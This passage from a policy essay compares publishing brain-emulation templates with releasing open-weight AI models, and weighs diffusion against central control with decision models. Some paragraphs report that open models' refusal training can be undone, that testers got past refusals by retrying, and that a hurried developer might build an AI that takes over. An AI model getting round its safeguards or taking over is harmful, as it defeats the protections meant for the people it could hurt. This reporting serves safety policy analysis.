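Bostrom agreed that openness would make it harder for one small group to monopolise AI, which was among the reasons Elon Musk gave for founding OpenAI. But he argued that once algorithms were public, who led would depend on computing power and data, so influence over AI would follow existing wealth and power more closely. The exception would be if hardware were plentiful and only one last insight were missing, because a small group that found it could combine it with what was already public and win.

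Bostrom also did not expect many separately owned AIs to keep one another in check reliably, because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw. He feared that a world without central coordination could not keep digital workers' pay from falling to subsistence level, as Hanson had predicted for emulations. Overall he judged that closer competition would increase existential risk, though he favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals. He considered a compromise in which a project starts open and closes later, but noted that people could then not treat its early openness as a promise to share.

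### Where open models stand in 2026

Open models are now a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) measures the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese.

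The size of the gap depends on the test. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for a public test. Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For hacking skills, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, and Epoch AI found six to seven in October. These figures show no clear trend.

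A lead of 93 days is about half the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. If a closed developer stopped for six months, a model that anyone can download could overtake its best public model. The real lead is probably longer, since companies have models they haven't released. But closed rivals may be closer behind than open ones. If so, ending open release would not give the leader much more time.

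Nobody has found a reliable way to stop users from removing an open-weight model's safeguards. Seger and colleagues reported the same in 2023, and AISI still finds that anyone with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Sometimes users don't even need to alter the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just tried again. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but added that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

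The two institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten tries. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would have been harder to break into.

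Such tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, not how often attackers use it. Faked sexual images remain the clearest case of real harm from open models. The Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 used Claude, a closed model, so keeping weights closed does not prevent misuse. But because Claude's weights were closed, the attackers had to work through Anthropic's service, where the company could monitor them and cut off their access.

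Governments have mostly left open weights alone. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release. The final version is voluntary and apparently leaves out open models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in August that officials were considering adding them. Limits on Chinese models are a separate negotiation, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The companies behind those models have been accused of copying American ones, but by mid-October the United States had not put them on its trade blacklist for it, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026),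 in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but in the same speech he asked for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government has yet to decide how to balance the two. The European Union partly exempted open models from its AI Act.

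### Has open release reduced concentration?

Open release has given customers more sellers to choose from. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and office tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. But according to the newsletter Interconnects, a few open models have most of the users, and most of the others have hardly any.

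Kapoor and colleagues thought, however, that open models were unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that make specialised chips and sell computing power. Publishing a model would not change who owns the data centres, and Amazon, which makes the leading American open model, is itself one of the largest sellers of cloud computing. Released models stay public, but users who can't afford to train their own depend on developers to keep publishing, and a developer can choose not to release its next model.

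Owning hardware would matter much more for emulations than it does for open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip per hour, those chips would cost about $70 an hour, which thousands of companies could pay. An emulation that needed 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, so publishing a template would at first help only those who already had large data centres. Open weights are encouraging evidence that publication can break one seller's hold on a product, but weak evidence that it can stop the owners of the most hardware from taking power.

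### How a template differs from a model

| | Open-weight model | Human template |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first copy | About $6 million of computing for Llama 2 in 2023 | Perhaps $100 billion for the first scan |
| Size of the file | About 3 terabytes for Kimi K3 | Perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes |
| Chips to run one copy | About 35 for Kimi K3 | Perhaps 20,000 |
| Can the owner recall it? | No | No |
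| How a rival catches up | Trains another model | Scans another person |
| Whose consent matters | Mainly the developer's | The scanned person's, and perhaps each copy's |
| Refusing misuse | Developers train it in, and users can train it out | The person decides, and changing that changes the person |
| Who can be hurt | Other people | Other people and the emulation |

The arguments about recall apply to emulations almost unchanged, but the arguments about competition need more care. A rival can copy much of a closed model's skill by distillation, which means training a new model on the closed model's answers. Someone could do the same to an emulated lawyer by collecting her advice and training an AI on it. The resulting AI would have many of her skills but would not be her. Keeping her template secret might therefore protect her from kidnapping better than it protects her owner's monopoly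 on her skills.

An AI model that leads today will be ordinary within a year, so a thief who steals an old one gains little over the models available for free. An emulated lawyer's skills may also become outdated, but a stolen copy of her could suffer just as much twenty years later.

Safeguards would be harder to add to a template. An AI company can train a model to refuse to help with a crime, although users may be able to undo the training. A faithful emulation already has a conscience, so it might refuse more thoughtfully than any model. But whoever holds the template could restart the emulation from the same saved state and ask again in different words, much as AISI's testers repeated their requests to DeepSeek V4-Pro. Making the emulation unable to give in would require changing its character so much that it might no longer be a faithful copy of the person who agreed to the scan.

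Consent would be difficult to get right. Hanson expects some people to publish their own templates willingly. They could not withdraw the templates later, and copies who woke up in a cruel laboratory would remember agreeing to something they now wanted to stop. The copies would also remember the secrets of clients and friends who had not consented.

Outside scrutiny, one of the best reasons to publish an AI model, could be harmful with brain emulations. Researchers can probe a model's weights without wronging anybody, unless the model has experiences. But they would have to experiment on a person to study how an emulation template behaves.

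### Three possible releases

An emulation needs software, a template and compute, so publishing the software or a template gives new abilities only to parties that already have the other two. This makes the marginal risk of publishing either one easier to estimate.

The risk in releasing emulation software is that someone with a stolen template and a data centre could then run that template. No human template exists yet, so releasing the software today would add almost no risk of this kind, although parts of it might help AI developers. That could change. If, for example, 200 organisations had enough compute, five of them had stolen templates, and only one of those five could write its own software, publication would let the other four run copies of people against their will. Defenders could repair flaws in the public code and watch the large data centres, and much would depend on Eckersley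 and Sandberg's condition that operators can secure the computers. If an emulation came to fit on a single chip, those with enough compute could grow from 200 organisations to millions of people, and the software would still be public.

The baseline for an animal scan depends on the animal. Anyone can already download the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, so another fly scan would add very little. A mouse scan would be a bigger step. Someone who wants to be cruel to a mouse can already buy one for much less than the $40 an hour that 20 chips would cost, so releasing the scan would add little cruelty by individuals, but a laboratory that ran thousands of copies could add a lot. The scan would also let many more groups study how mammal brains work, which would bring human emulation closer for both careful and careless developers. That effect is probably larger than the direct harm to mice, but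 much harder to estimate.

A human template would do worst on this test. The threats include forced labour, interrogation, and experiments to find weaknesses in other copies of the same person. Before publication, only the owner and successful thieves could do these things, but afterwards anyone with enough compute could. With hundreds of holders, at least one would probably be cruel. The price of compute would limit the number of holders for some years, but no other existing defence would help much. For example, websites can take down faked sexual images, but takedowns would not stop someone from mistreating a copy in private.

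Publication could still be the lesser evil if the alternative were a sole owner building a private army. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe, and they admit that their framework can't be used to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. We can use it to show that publishing a template would be very dangerous for the person copied, but not to decide whether that danger is worth accepting to prevent a dictatorship.

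The framework could also give a misleading answer if assessors compared each release only with what was already public. Suppose a research institute publishes a detailed scan of a dead donor's brain before anyone has working emulation software. The release appears to add no risk, because nobody can run the scan. Twenty years later another group publishes the software, and anyone who kept the scan and has enough compute can emulate the donor. The donor may have agreed to brain research without imagining being woken up. Since the institute could not withdraw the scan after publishing it, it would have to assess the release as if the software already existed.

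## What lies between full openness and a single controller?

Emulation needs software, a template and compute, so a government or a group of developers could spread one of these and restrict the others. They could also let a few rivals hold all three, or keep everything closed until the technology passed stated tests.

### Open research, closed human scans

Researchers could publish their methods, animal wiring diagrams and emulation software while guarding every human scan. Many groups could then learn to build emulations and look for flaws in the code, but nobody could download a human scan. A rival that wanted its own workforce of human emulations would have to find a volunteer and pay for a scan.

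In December 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed something similar for today's far coarser images of living brains. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy* (2026), scientists sharing such images would have to check who was asking, review each request, meet strict security standards and restrict access from six countries, including China and Russia. Neuroscientists objected that the rule would cover nearly all NIH-funded research on people, however small the risk of identifying a participant. One research consortium said compliance could cost each institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. It suggested tiers of access instead, with tighter limits on data that could more easily identify someone.

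Tiered access would suit emulation too. Nobody could run today's brain images as a person, so restricting them heavily would do little to prevent misuse of emulation. But a synapse-level scan of a whole brain would probably contain its owner's memories, and removing the name would not make it anonymous. Developers would need to agree on the tiers before anyone made such a scan.

Open research could also speed up AI. The online essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem does harm, because AI companies will use the partial results. It cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to find the brain's "core algorithm". It also argues that secrecy is unlikely to help, because such a large, long project would probably leak.

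A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* replies that the danger depends on what researchers publish. A wiring diagram is a snapshot that might show what an animal knows but shows little about how it works out something new, which is what AI developers would want to copy. The commenter thinks wiring diagrams could also make AI safer by helping scientists find the groups of neurons behind drives such as compassion. But publishing only wiring diagrams would do little to prevent capture, because rivals also need the learning rules.

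The arrangement fails if a human scan leaks, because a thief with enough compute could immediately run it on the public software. If five organisations hold scans and each has a 1 percent chance of a breach per year, the chance of at least one theft over twenty years is about 63 percent.

### A few rival projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging all Western work on AGI into one project with keeping several. Forethought finds the overall effect very unclear, but guesses that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

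A merger would end racing between Western projects, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. But rivals do some good by scrutinising one another's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible. Pooling Western computers might lengthen the West's lead over China and leave time to pause, but China might pool its own in response, and a larger bureaucracy might innovate less.

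Forethought worries about races to build AI partly because a hurried developer might build a system that takes over. A faithful copy of an ordinary person is less likely to take over, but a developer racing to emulate someone might skip trials on mice or start a human emulation before the model of learning worked, and the emulated person would be the first to suffer.

A single project would have fewer systems to break into and more money to defend them, but it would also attract more determined attacks. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects combined. The security of emulations also depends on which projects hold which templates. If three projects each hold a different person's template, a thief could get a workforce by breaching any one of them, but each emulated person is exposed to only one project's mistakes. If the projects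 share their templates, each person is exposed to the mistakes of all three.

Forethought argues that a single AI project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose its abuses, and could more easily build secret loyalties into its AI. This argument applies even more strongly to emulation, because a project could scan a loyal person without hiding anything in the code, and experts who inspected the software would find nothing wrong. Rules could require the project to share access and submit to checks, but Forethought points out that such policies would be easier to reverse than competitive pressure.

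How many projects would be enough? Suppose, for illustration, that each project has a 50 percent chance of joining an abuse of power, which succeeds only if all of them join, and a 1 percent chance each year of having a template stolen.

| Number of projects | Chance that all join the abuse | Chance of a theft within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 13% | 26% |
| 5 | 3% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 63% |

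Going from one project to three removes most of the danger of abuse, while going from three to ten removes much less and adds far more danger of theft. This favours having a few projects, but only if they are independent. One government might be able to give orders to all of them, and the largest might be able to seize power without the others.

The projects might also collude, a danger that Forethought does not discuss. Forethought argues that a market can support a second AGI project if revenue is more than double the cost of one, but this might not hold for emulation. If two projects offered equally good emulated lawyers, each would undercut the other until the price barely covered hardware and training, and neither would recover the $100 billion it might have spent on a scan. They could avoid this by fixing prices or dividing up the professions, with one taking law and the other medicine.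 If they secretly divided the market, each would know enough to ruin the other, so both would have a reason to keep quiet about each other's abuses.

Even honest rivals may not stay equal. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. If three emulation projects of equal size could each double every four weeks, one that began growing 12 weeks before the others would be eight times as large as each of them when they began.

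Forethought suggests limiting such a lead in AI by making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. The equivalent for emulation would be selling an older template, which means handing over a person. Making the leader share its software and scan its rivals' volunteers at cost would be better. Scanning may end up in one huge plant anyway, which several projects could use while keeping their own templates and computers. But the plant's operator could secretly keep a copy of every scan, so each project would want its own staff there.

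### Restrict first, open later

Developers could instead limit emulation to a few holders while they tested it, then spread it if the tests went well. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes a formal case for this sequence in AI. In their model, a regulator either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the product. This achieves the best outcome for society in the model even if developers are too optimistic and the regulator can't tell what they believe. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of a limited trial.

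But Guerreiro and colleagues find testing valuable when deployment is reversible. A regulator can end a trial in which customers hire emulations that run on the developer's computers, but not one in which customers receive the template.

A trial could still test whether emulations stay sane and keep forming memories for months, how quickly defenders find stolen compute, and whether hired attackers can extract a dummy template. It could not show how a thousand careless owners would behave, or how far wages would fall once anyone could make copies.

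Economists disagree about delay in AI partly because they make different assumptions about this kind of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that may turn out to be disastrous and that some industries could not then abandon. If *μ* is the chance that a disaster will ever come and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, each year without one reduces the odds:

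odds after *t* years = *μ* / (1 − *μ*) × e^(−*λt*)

If a technology starts with a 10 percent chance of proving disastrous, and any disaster would take ten years on average to arrive, ten years without one would reduce the chance to about 4 percent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast however many industries use the technology, which is a poor assumption for emulation. If nobody outside one guarded building has a template, ten years without a theft elsewhere is no evidence that wider access would be safe.

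Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that regulators learn about harms from real use. This generally favours faster adoption, because the harms come to light sooner and people can respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the work, acknowledges that the argument is weaker if people can't undo what they have done. They could not undo the release of a template.

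Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and assume that nobody can reverse the spread of the technology. They recommend that the regulator cap how much a company may expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, the company wants to expand more than the public would like, so the public doesn't lose if the company chooses to go slower than the cap. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. For emulation, a cap could let three organisations hold the technology at first, then ten, then thirty, with the regulator pausing before each increase to examine thefts and abuses.

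### Open now or wait?

When a decision is irreversible, there is usually reason to wait for more information. Climate policy is a partial exception, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so waiting also does lasting damage. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that, for this reason, acting soon is typically the better policy in realistic climate models. The decision about emulation is harder, because a government can repeal a carbon tax but cannot take back a published template, and if one group captures control of the technology during the wait, that may be permanent too.

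A simple inequality can illustrate the choice. Open now if

*B* + *qK* > *pH*

where *B* is the benefit gained by not waiting, *q* is the chance that someone captures the technology during the wait, *K* is the cost of capture, *p* is the chance that openness proves harmful, and *H* is the size of that harm. The following values are invented. Let *B* = 1, *q* = 0.05, *K* = 100 and *p* = 0.1, so that waiting has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.

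- If *H* = 40, opening has an expected cost of 0.1 × 40 = 4, so it is better to open.
- If *H* = 80, opening has an expected cost of 0.1 × 80 = 8, so it is better to wait.

The answer changes at *H* = 60. It is also sensitive to small changes in *q*, the chance of capture. With *H* at 80, raising *q* from 5 percent to just over 7 percent would be enough to favour opening, and nobody can estimate *q* that precisely.

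| Input | Someone who favours diffusion may think | Someone who favours central control may think |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, chance of capture | High, because sole control tempts anyone | Low, if a decent government is in charge |
| *K*, cost of capture | Enormous, perhaps a permanent dictatorship | Smaller, if the likely ruler is benign |
| *p*, chance of harm from openness | Low, if operators can secure their computers | High, because some holder will be cruel or careless |
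| *H*, size of that harm | Limited, because rivals and defenders respond | Enormous, because nobody can recall the copies |

Both sides could agree that a dictatorship and mass enslavement of stolen copies would be equally terrible, and that the benefit of opening a little sooner is tiny by comparison. If they did, *K* and *H* would cancel out, and the choice would depend on whether capture during the wait is more likely than harm from openness. Much of the dispute is about those two probabilities.

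The inequality flatters both sides, however. It treats openness as a complete protection against capture, although whoever owned the most hardware might still take power. It also treats waiting as a complete protection against the harms of openness, although opening later could still go wrong. If *q*₀ is the chance of capture after opening and *p*₁ is the chance that a later opening proves harmful, a fairer rule is to open now if

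*B* + (*q* − *q*₀)*K* > (*p* − *p*₁)*H*

If openness only reduces the chance of capture from 5 percent to 3 percent, the left side falls to 3, and waiting becomes better even when *H* is 40. If openness fully prevents capture but waiting only halves the chance of harm, from 10 percent to 5 percent, the right side falls to 4 when *H* is 80, and opening becomes better. Advocates of diffusion therefore need evidence that openness would prevent capture, and advocates of delay need evidence that waiting would make opening safer.

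### A controller who never opens

If each wait lasts a year and yields no new information, a controller using the original inequality with *H* at 80 would decide to wait again every year. Two years of waiting would have an expected loss of about 12, compared with 8 for opening at the start. After ten years, the chance of capture would have reached 40 percent. A controller who enjoyed holding power would have even less reason to stop waiting, and could always justify the delay by asking for another test.

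*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier work on when waiting keeps an option open. The person waiting needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what they can lose meanwhile, and a real decision to make at the end. People outside an emulation project might have none of these. They cannot rely on Koh and Sanguanmoo's result either, because it assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society.

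A fixed opening date would help a little if the technology opened automatically unless independent testers found a specific danger. Five organisations could also hold sealed copies of the software, and any three of them could publish it together. The controller could then not block release alone, but three dishonest holders could publish too early. Rivals would also need to build scanners and computers during the wait.

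Limiting the controller's growth might help more. If it could run only a hundred emulations during the tests, it would have too few to replace an army or outgrow an economy. Suppose this cut the chance of capture from 5 percent to 1. In the original inequality, the expected loss from waiting would fall from 6 to 2, and waiting would be better even with *H* at 40. But the limit would work only if people outside the project could count the emulations and shut down the extra ones, and a controller with no equal could refuse to let them in.
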